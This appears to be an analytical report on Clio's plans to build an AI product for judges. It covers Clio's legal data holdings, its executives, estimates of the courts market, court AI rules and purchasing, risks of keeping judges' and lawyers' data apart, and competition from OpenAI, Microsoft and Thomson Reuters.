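vLex brought a large library and an AI assistant that uses it. Clio describes the library as more than one billion documents from 110 jurisdictions, including court decisions, with additions by editors. The assistant, Vincent, bases its answers on these documents, much as the Pakistani judges' chatbot drew on a collection of rulings and statutes.

Once it had both, Clio could sell legal research as well as office software. Previously, a lawyer who kept a client's file in Clio needed another service, such as Westlaw, to research the law. In October 2025 the company introduced Clio Work, which combines the client's file with vLex's library. Datta said Clio uses a mix of leading general AI models and models it has tuned for law. If the courts product does the same, a court that buys it will depend partly on outside AI companies, as Learned Hand's customers do.

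Newton thinks the library protects Clio from competitors. He told LawSites that data was the only lasting advantage he believed in, and called OpenAI an "omnipresent threat". He told Ward-Brennan in *Clio founder* that only Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had legal data of similar breadth and depth. Sacra ranks vLex's collection third, behind theirs. But judging by Ho and Martin's comparisons with general-purpose models, having one of the two largest collections has not guaranteed the best product.

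American court decisions are public and free of copyright, but collecting them from all the courts and keeping the collection current takes work. In 2017 ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup, paid Casemaker $900,000 for a case-law database and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for updates. ROSS closed in 2021. Casemaker merged with Fastcase, which merged with vLex, so Clio now owns the data.

ROSS wants to reopen and says its contract for updates runs until 2029. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Clio asked a federal court in October 2026 to rule that it doesn't have to supply the updates. Clio argues that ROSS stopped paying in 2020 and said nothing for more than five years. Clio isn't trying to stop ROSS from reopening or using the older cases it already has.

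A second company, Alexi, claims that a lawsuit by Fastcase is "sham litigation" that Clio engineered to stifle competition, according to a headline in Canadian Lawyer. A startup that wants to build AI for judges also needs case law, though neither dispute is about courts. The ROSS contract suggests that a startup can afford this if an owner is willing to sell. But mergers leave fewer owners to buy from, and some of them, like Clio, want to sell to judges themselves.

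### How a filing reaches Clio Docket

Case law records what judges decided, while a docket also shows what each side asked for and argued, which is closer to what a judge has to read. Clio got its docket data from Docket Alarm, a company founded by Michael Sander that passed to Fastcase, then to vLex, then to Clio. It is now called Clio Docket, and Clio made it available in Clio Work on 18 August 2026, a week before it announced Arredondo's appointment.

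Suppose the insurer in the earlier example asks the judge to reject the shopkeeper's storm claim without a trial. The insurer's lawyer files the motion electronically, and it appears on the court's public docket. The shopkeeper's lawyer has already linked that docket to the client's file in Clio, so the software sends an alert about the new entry. The lawyer retrieves the motion, looks up similar motions from other cases and the orders that followed, and starts drafting a response in Clio Work. The new deadlines and tasks go into Clio Manage, the practice management product.

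The motion may also become part of Clio's collection. Lawyers often pay each time they retrieve a document from a court's system. Clio says that once someone has bought a document and added it to the shared collection, other customers can open it without buying it again. Clio counts more than one billion federal and state filings in the collection. It gives the same figure for vLex's whole library, so the two counts may overlap.

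Coverage varies by court. A collection that grows through lawyers' purchases probably has the most material from the courts where those lawyers are busiest. It may have much less from small county courts, where judges are more likely to work without a clerk.

### Why dockets help in building a tool for judges

Finished cases are good test material. Clio's developers could run a trial version of the product on the insurer's motion, the shopkeeper's response and the exhibits, then compare its summary with the judge's order. With thousands of such cases, they could learn which kinds of filing the product handles badly. The Michigan Supreme Court tested Learned Hand on its own past cases in a similar way, but Clio could do much of this testing before any court signed up.

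Arredondo told LawSites that he wanted to build and test against this flow of real filings. Years earlier, he had joked to Sander that he was so jealous of Docket Alarm's data that he fantasised about stealing it.

The public docket leaves out bench memos and sealed evidence, both of which Clio would need. Without the memos, the developers would have few examples of the document that many judges would most want from the product. And if the developers treat every past order as correct, the software could repeat judges' mistakes.

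The data will also help Clio more than it helps the judge. The judge already has every paper in the case, so she doesn't need to buy the insurer's motion. Searching for similar motions in other courts could be useful, but a judge's main problem is usually having too much to read.

Clio's competitor Harvey has also connected its legal AI product to court records. *Harvey and PacerPro Announce Partnership To Connect Docket Data* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes an agreement from the same month that gives lawyers using Harvey access to their firm's past and current court filings. That access is narrower than a collection shared among all customers.

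### Arredondo's earlier products

Before he worked in technology, Arredondo litigated patent cases at Kirkland & Ellis and Quinn Emanuel, where Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, also practised. He cofounded Casetext in 2013. One of its early successes was CARA, which LawSites calls the first brief analyser. A lawyer uploaded a brief, and CARA used its text and citations to suggest relevant cases the brief had left out. The same method could help a judge, since both sides may have missed an important precedent, or one side may have omitted it deliberately.

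Casetext later made CoCounsel, an assistant based on a large language model that could review documents and draft legal memos. Thomson Reuters bought the company in 2023 for $650 million in cash. Arredondo joined Thomson Reuters as a vice president and worked on CoCounsel until the end of 2025. He then spent several months on a project at Cornell that used language models to annotate the code of conduct for federal judges with Jewish, Islamic and Roman Catholic writing on judicial ethics.

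His interest in courts goes back to Casetext's early days, when he noticed that judges' offices were using Parallel Search, which Casetext had built for litigators and never marketed to courts. This is encouraging for Clio because it suggests that some judges will adopt a good research tool without much persuasion. However, it doesn't fit very well with Clio's argument that courts need a product of their own, since those judges were apparently happy with one made for lawyers.

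Arredondo reports to Clio's chief product officer, John Foreman, according to Global Legal Post. Besides the courts product, Clio wants him to help develop AI for the rest of its platform. That could be useful if both need the same features, but law firms already pay Clio $500 million a year, and their requests may well come first.

### His plans for the courts product

Arredondo described principles rather than features in his August interview with LawSites. He said Clio should look for the most useful things it could do for courts without causing harm, intended or not. Lawyers sometimes call software "fiduciary grade", meaning good enough for someone with a duty to a client. Arredondo thinks "judiciary grade" should be a separate standard.

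He would start by removing functions that judges don't need, such as help with mergers or preparing to question witnesses before trial. This is probably the easiest part of the job, and it should make the product simpler to use. Clio would also have to change any remaining functions designed to build one side's case, and a judge could not tell from the menus whether it had done so.

He also wants to allow for differences between courts. An appeals judge usually reviews one long, finished record to decide whether the lower court made a mistake. A trial judge gets a stream of motions in cases that are still changing, and a magistrate judge may spend the day deciding which emails a company must hand over. Separate tools for each would suit the work better than one general assistant, but they would cost more to build and test. State courts add to the expense because their procedures and filing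 systems differ.

Arredondo's third aim is to help courts handle the growing number of filings from people without lawyers. Software could find the legal claims in a long, confused complaint, or point out that a required form is missing. He has not said whether Clio would give this help only to the judge or also to the person filing. Helping people before they file might prevent more of the confusion, but Clio would then be helping one side write its papers and the judge assess them.

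When LawSites asked whether AI would replace judges, he answered "absolutely not", then said he didn't see it "fully replacing judges", a weaker answer that may just have been loose wording. He left open whether the product would draft rulings or recommend who should win, which will affect judges' independence far more than a promise not to replace them.

### Three billion tokens a day

Arredondo's estimate of the tokens reaching dockets in one day equals about 2.25 billion words, or 7.5 million pages at 300 words a page. Neither he nor LawSites gave a source for the estimate.

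Figures from Los Angeles County allow a rough check of Arredondo's estimate. The county has about 3% of the American population, and people file some 1.2 million cases there each year. At the same rate, people would file about 40 million cases a year nationwide, or 160,000 every working day. The estimate would then mean nearly 50 pages for each new case, including minor ones. That seems high but not absurd, because lawyers keep filing papers for months or years after a case begins, and some exhibits run to hundreds of pages.

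Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how much a judge has to read. Many cases settle or end without a contested motion, and nobody needs to study every exhibit in them. A court considering buying the software would learn more by counting the pages attached to motions its own judges must decide.

### The claim of an industry first

When Clio hired Arredondo, Harris-Davison wrote in City AM that Clio was the first legal AI company "of its size and scale" to build a dedicated product for judges. Without the qualifier about size, the claim would be wrong, because another company, Learned Hand, was already selling to courts.

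With them, the claim is defensible but not very significant. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis are much larger than Clio. Asplund's article puts Westlaw's revenue alone at $2.9 billion. California courts already use the two companies' AI, so Clio is first only if their products don't count because they were designed mainly for lawyers. Clio also had only a plan at that point, while its competitors had software that judges could use.

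### What the courts business could be worth

Clio has not given a figure for the size of the courts market, and nobody seems to have published a national total for what American courts spend on AI. Courts' general technology budgets would be a poor substitute, because much of that money goes to essential filing systems, networks and equipment.

The two California contracts allow a rough estimate of the market's size. If the rest of the country has as many judges and other judicial officers per resident as Los Angeles, there are about 20,000 in state courts, and federal judges bring the total to roughly 22,000. If every judge and two staff members per judge had access at Riverside's price of about $1,400 a user, the market would be worth around $95 million a year. At the Los Angeles price of about $52,000 per judge, which probably also covers development work, it would be worth more than $1.1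 billion.

Clio would get only part of this. If 20% of courts bought a product like this, slightly more than the 17% already using generative AI in the 2025 national survey, and Clio won a quarter of them, it would earn $5 million to $60 million a year, or 1% to 12% of its current recurring revenue. The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range, because courts would expect a bulk discount and AI model prices tend to fall.

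Sacra calculates that investors paid 12.5 times recurring revenue for Clio's shares in November 2025. At that rate, even $20 million a year from courts would add $250 million to Clio's value, which would easily justify hiring two well-known executives and a small team. BetaKit reported that Clio hopes to go public, and a new market with few competitors would help Clio's pitch to investors even before it brought in much money.

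The courts business could also help Clio sell to law firms, since lawyers may like using software from the company that supplies the judge's. Clio would have to be careful with that argument, because if lawyers came to think a Clio subscription helped them predict the output of the judge's software, the other side would have a good reason to object to the court using that software.

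## Court rules, procurement and rivals since October 2026

When McCormack left the American Arbitration Association on 2 October 2026, Clio's courts business had two well-known executives but no product to sell. Even with a finished product, Clio would need a court whose rules let judges use it and whose officials were willing to pay for it. Large court systems can take years to settle both matters.

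### The rules in California, the federal courts and New York

California's Judicial Council approved a statewide rule on 18 July 2025 that lets each court adopt or ban generative AI. *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* (Clough, 2025) reports that the head of the council's AI task force praised the rule for giving courts that choice. A court that allows generative AI must have its own written policy. California has 58 trial courts, one for each county, so Clio could face 58 policies in the state.

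The statewide rule sets minimum terms for those policies. Judges and staff may not enter confidential information into a public AI system, and they must take reasonable steps to check the AI's output and correct its mistakes. The duty to disclose is much weaker, since it covers only work for the public that AI wrote entirely. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) tell readers in the headline of the CalMatters investigation's Spanish version, *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, that they won't know whether the assistant is reviewing their case.

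The federal courts still work under interim AI guidance from July 2025, which the judiciary never published. Outsiders know its contents mainly from a letter from Robert Conrad of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to Senator Grassley. The guidance asks users to verify everything AI produces and recommends extreme care with new legal questions. It also covers the confidentiality and security of court data, though the letter doesn't give the terms. It asks users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, to whom, and whether disclosure fits with their other duties. Nearly all of this is advice, so a judge who ignored it would not clearly be breaking a rule.

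Permanent rules are some way off. In September 2026, Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the federal AI task force, said its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and drafted 30 recommendations, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. He expected more within a year. For now, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, as Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

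Thomas also described what federal appeals courts already do with AI. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals last year, and the court uses AI to turn their often handwritten filings into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use it to check tens of thousands of filings against their formatting and procedural rules. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, said the software doesn't reject anything, but lets the clerk's office ask for a corrected version. Software for these tasks might suit Clio as a first product. The tasks are less impressive than writing a bench memo, but staff can usually spot and fix a mistake before it affects a ruling.

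New York took a more centralised approach in October 2025, adopting one interim policy for every judge and employee in the state system. According to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025), the policy covers all court-owned devices and court work on any other device, such as a judge's personal laptop. The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025) reports that staff may use only approved products. According to its headline, these must run on private models, which keep what users type separate from the public versions. The policy warns that AI can produce inaccurate, biased or invented material, so users have to check its output. It does not appear to require judges to tell litigants about AI use.

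New York's policy also makes training compulsory. But eight months later, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that the centre knew of no state that specifically required AI training for judicial officers. Either the centre overlooked New York's requirement, or the requirement is less strict for judges than it sounds.

New York is harder for a vendor to enter than California but worth more. A judge in California could persuade one court to run a small trial, as happened in Riverside. New York judges have to wait until a product is on the approved list, but every court in the state can then use it. The list may change as the court system's AI committee continues its work. The committee published its first annual report, with recommendations and ethical frameworks, in January 2026, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and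 the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026).

### How the federal courts bought AI for legal research

The best publicly documented purchases of AI by a court system are of Lexis and Westlaw products. In November 2024, LexisNexis (2024) announced a seven-year contract to give every federal judge and their staff unlimited access to its research service. The contract lets the judiciary turn on Lexis+ AI, which answers legal questions and drafts documents. In April 2025, Thomson Reuters announced a similar contract, with options for more than 25,000 users across the federal courts and public defenders' offices (*Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel*, 2025).

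The judiciary had bought the right to turn on both AI systems but still had to decide whether to do so, although Legal IT Insider's *ICYMI* concluded that it now had access to both. Conrad asked the Judicial Conference, the body of senior judges that makes policy for the federal courts, whether to turn them on. The proceedings of the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) for 10 March show that the committee on court administration had begun to consult five other committees, which deal with the budget, judges' conduct, public defenders, information technology and the judiciary's relations with Congress and the public. The committee would decide once it had heard from more of them. By then, more than 15 months had passed since the LexisNexis contract, and no decision seems to have become public since.

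In the Northwestern survey of late 2025, federal judges who used AI favoured legal products such as these, so some judges evidently already had access, perhaps through local trials or personal accounts.

Cost is one reason for the delay. The budget committee was looking at what AI in the research contracts would cost the whole judiciary in the long run. The companies haven't disclosed their prices, but at the roughly $1,400 per user that Riverside paid Learned Hand, 25,000 users would cost $35 million a year. Money was already short, and at the same meeting the Conference extended a freeze on replacing some of the law clerks who handle cases brought by people without lawyers. The freeze applies in districts with more of these clerks than the current staffing formula allows and will last until at least fiscal year 2029. McCormack could argue that software would help courts manage without those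 clerks, though a judge might reply that if there is $35 million to spend, the courts should spend it on clerks.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had an advantage in this market that Clio lacks. They could add AI to the renewal of something the courts had to buy anyway, which let the courts put off the debate over using it. A new AI supplier has to get through most of that debate before it wins a contract.

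### The steps for a new supplier

A mid-sized county court that wanted Clio's future product for its civil judges would probably start with a pilot in which a few research attorneys run it on motions the court has already decided, as Michigan did with Learned Hand. The court's technology staff would then review the product's security, including where Clio stores the filings, which Clio employees can open them, how long Clio keeps them, and which outside AI companies receive the text.

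A court normally has to invite competing bids if the price is above a certain limit. After a pilot, staff may describe what they need in terms of the one product they have used, and a rival could complain that the court wrote the tender for Clio. A cooperative purchasing contract like Learned Hand's avoids much of this. Getting Clio onto a similar contract would be a sensible early job for McCormack, and it doesn't depend on the product being finished.

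The contract should specify how the court will evaluate the product, before anyone has a reason to defend it. The court could measure how long an attorney spends on a summary judgment motion with and without the tool, and have someone else check a random sample of the memos for missing evidence.

The software also has to work with the court's filing system, which may soon change. The federal judiciary is replacing its system and wanted some of the new system's functions to reach all courts in 2026. If Clio connected its product to the old system now, it might have to redo the work within a few years.

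McCormack's contacts will help most at the start, when a court is deciding whom to talk to. Some states restrict what former officials can sell to the bodies they used to run, but these limits often expire after a year or two, and she left the Michigan court nearly four years ago. A cautious court would still check its own state's rules and keep any judge who is her friend from scoring the bids.

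### One supplier for judges and lawyers

A lawyer who keeps a client's file in Clio could soon appear before a judge who drafts in Clio. How the company would keep the client's file separate from the judge's drafts is an open question. Ho and Martin raise a closely related worry about AI companies reading a judge's prompts.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long sold to both judges and lawyers. Legal IT Insider notes that such court contracts have traditionally pressured lawyers to get the same tools. But a legal database mostly gives judges and lawyers the same public material. An AI product for judges would also receive their questions and unfinished drafts, and Clio's practice management software holds lawyers' private notes about their clients.

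If a shopkeeper sues an insurer over storm damage, her lawyer's file in Clio might record that she would settle for $40,000, while the judge's clerk might ask Clio's court product whether her statement about a burst pipe is enough to get the case to trial. The insurer would want to see the settlement figure, and both sides would want to see the clerk's question. A direct leak is the most obvious danger but probably not the most likely, because software companies have long experience keeping customers' files apart.

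A less obvious risk is that Clio could learn from thousands of questions from chambers which arguments trouble judges and which they skip. Clio could use that to improve the advice its software gives lawyers, without revealing what any one judge had asked. Lawyers who used other software would be at a disadvantage, and judges would have unknowingly helped to create that disadvantage.

A court could deal with much of this in the contract. It could require Clio to store court data separately, encrypted with keys that only the court holds while the data is in storage. It could also forbid Clio, and the outside companies whose models Clio uses, to use prompts or drafts from chambers to train or improve anything Clio sells to lawyers. Separating the staff would be harder, because Arredondo, who is also meant to help with AI for the rest of Clio's platform, could carry lessons from one product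 to the other without copying any files.

Some court files would need even more protection. The Judicial Conference's committee on court administration is having its research agency repeat a 2016 study of harm to people who cooperated with prosecutors, because court filings can reveal who they are. A leak from such a file could endanger someone's life. It might be better to keep sealed criminal material out of the product, at least for the first few years.

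An outside auditor could check whether the separation works, for example by planting a distinctive phrase in a judge's test account and trying to retrieve it from a lawyer's account. The auditor should also review the log of every time a Clio employee opened court data. An ordinary security audit would cover some of this, but it would not check whether the product favors Clio's own customers.

A different test is needed for cases where Clio's software helped write the shopkeeper's brief and then summarises it for the judge, because it might describe the brief more favourably if the style is familiar. The auditor could take a set of old motions and prepare two versions of each brief with the same arguments, one written with Clio's assistant and one without. If the bench memos consistently favoured the Clio versions, the court would have to reject the product or wait for a fix. The court should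 choose the auditor itself and publish the results, because litigants, above all, need to trust them.

Clio has said very little about this beyond naming judicial independence as the first priority in August. The September release, carried by Legal Futures, describes a platform with more than 400,000 legal professionals as "a strong foundation for serving courts". That may be true commercially, but those same professionals are the reason a court would ask for its data to be kept separate. Clio does not appear to have explained how it would divide the data or who would audit it.

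The company also has court cases of its own, including the ROSS lawsuit that Ambrogi reported. A judge who drafted with Clio's product might wonder whether to hear such a case. Thomson Reuters brought its own lawsuit against ROSS in federal courts that use Westlaw. Using a company's research service hasn't normally been a reason to step aside, but software that helps write rulings may be different. A federal judge who is unsure can ask the Judicial Conference's conduct committee for a private opinion. The committee issued 23 of these in about six months before March 2026, taking 12 days on average.

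### Clio after the appointment

Clio does not seem to have announced a pilot, a court customer or another senior hire for its courts business between McCormack's appointment and early December. Press coverage of its October conference mentioned no product for judges. In *Legal tech giant undergoes major refresh*, a report on the company's new branding, Taylor (2026) writes that Clio's influence now extends to public bodies and "the judicial system". This may refer only to courts that subscribe to vLex's research service.

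Newton's conference speech was about how quickly lawyers adopt AI once they trust it. Mach reports that he cited OpenAI figures showing that the number of weekly Codex users among legal professionals grew 108-fold between February and June 2026. Codex is OpenAI's AI agent for software work. Growth that fast usually starts from a very small number, and it's a poor guide to courts, where a judge who wants to use AI may still need approval from a technology office, a budget committee and the chief judge.

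Two months without an announcement is too short a time to judge McCormack's work. A court might well spend that long on the security review alone, and public bodies often announce a pilot only after it has begun.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Thomson Reuters

OpenAI released Astra for Law, a version of its GPT-6 model for legal work, on 17 September 2026, the day before news broke of McCormack's move to Clio. It came with 26 plugins, which let ChatGPT users search or work in other companies' products. In *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) lists as many as he could find, including one from Clio that brings lawyers' case files and the legal library behind Vincent, Clio's research assistant, into Codex. Clio now supplies the company that Newton called an omnipresent threat, presumably because lawyers who like ChatGPT would otherwise get their case law from someone else.

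Another plugin, which may matter more to courts, connects ChatGPT to CourtListener, the collection of court records run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. A court with a secure ChatGPT account could use it to build a basic research assistant, somewhat like the playground that Ho and Martin proposed, without buying anything from Clio. The assistant would lack separate workflows for each type of motion, and court staff would have to test and maintain it themselves.

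Microsoft followed on 15 October with Copilot for Legal, which adds more than 20 legal skills to its Copilot assistant. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts it as the fourth such launch in five months, after Anthropic's in May, Google's in August and OpenAI's. Most of the skills are for lawyers who handle contracts. For example, Copilot can compare an agreement with a company's standard terms and suggest edits in Word as tracked changes. Some skills, such as building a case timeline or drafting a structured legal memo, would be useful in chambers. Microsoft's list of partners includes Harvey, Legora and a Thomson Reuters product, but not Clio.

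Copilot for Legal builds on a contract tool that about 1,800 people used during six months of early access. They generated nearly 100,000 edits with it and kept about 70% of them. That is a respectable rate for a tool whose user reads every suggestion, but it doesn't measure how many of the kept edits were wrong, which a judge would need to know. Microsoft released no results from an independent test.

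Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft seems to be selling its legal product to courts yet. The customers Microsoft named were a law firm and an energy company's lawyer. But courts already use both companies' AI through other products. Learned Hand uses OpenAI's models among others, and some California courts use Microsoft's general Copilot. Judges in England and Wales have Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official devices. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), tells them to keep private information out of public AI tools and explains where to report mistakes.

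Microsoft could probably move into courts faster than OpenAI. It made the legal skills available to existing Copilot customers worldwide on launch day, so a court that already pays for Copilot may be able to use them without a new tender. Local rules could still prevent that. New York, for instance, allows only approved tools. Clio would have to show a court that has Copilot that its own product is enough of an improvement to justify a separate contract.

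For now, Clio's most direct large rival is Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters' *Stay informed* advertises CoCounsel workflows for judges that cover review, preparation and drafting, with citations to Westlaw and its practice guides. The sales pitch, about rising caseloads and AI-written filings, is close to McCormack's. Thomson Reuters, Arredondo's former employer, can therefore already claim to offer what he proposes, a product made to a judge's standard.

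Thomson Reuters also has a role in advising courts on AI. Its research institute runs the AI Policy Consortium jointly with the National Center for State Courts, and Thomson Reuters describes a consortium webinar in which a federal magistrate judge and a law professor explained how they use generative AI. Court officials can learn a good deal from such events, and there is no sign that the consortium steers them towards CoCounsel, but the company gets to know many of the people who will later choose a product. McCormack also knows some of them from her own committee work.
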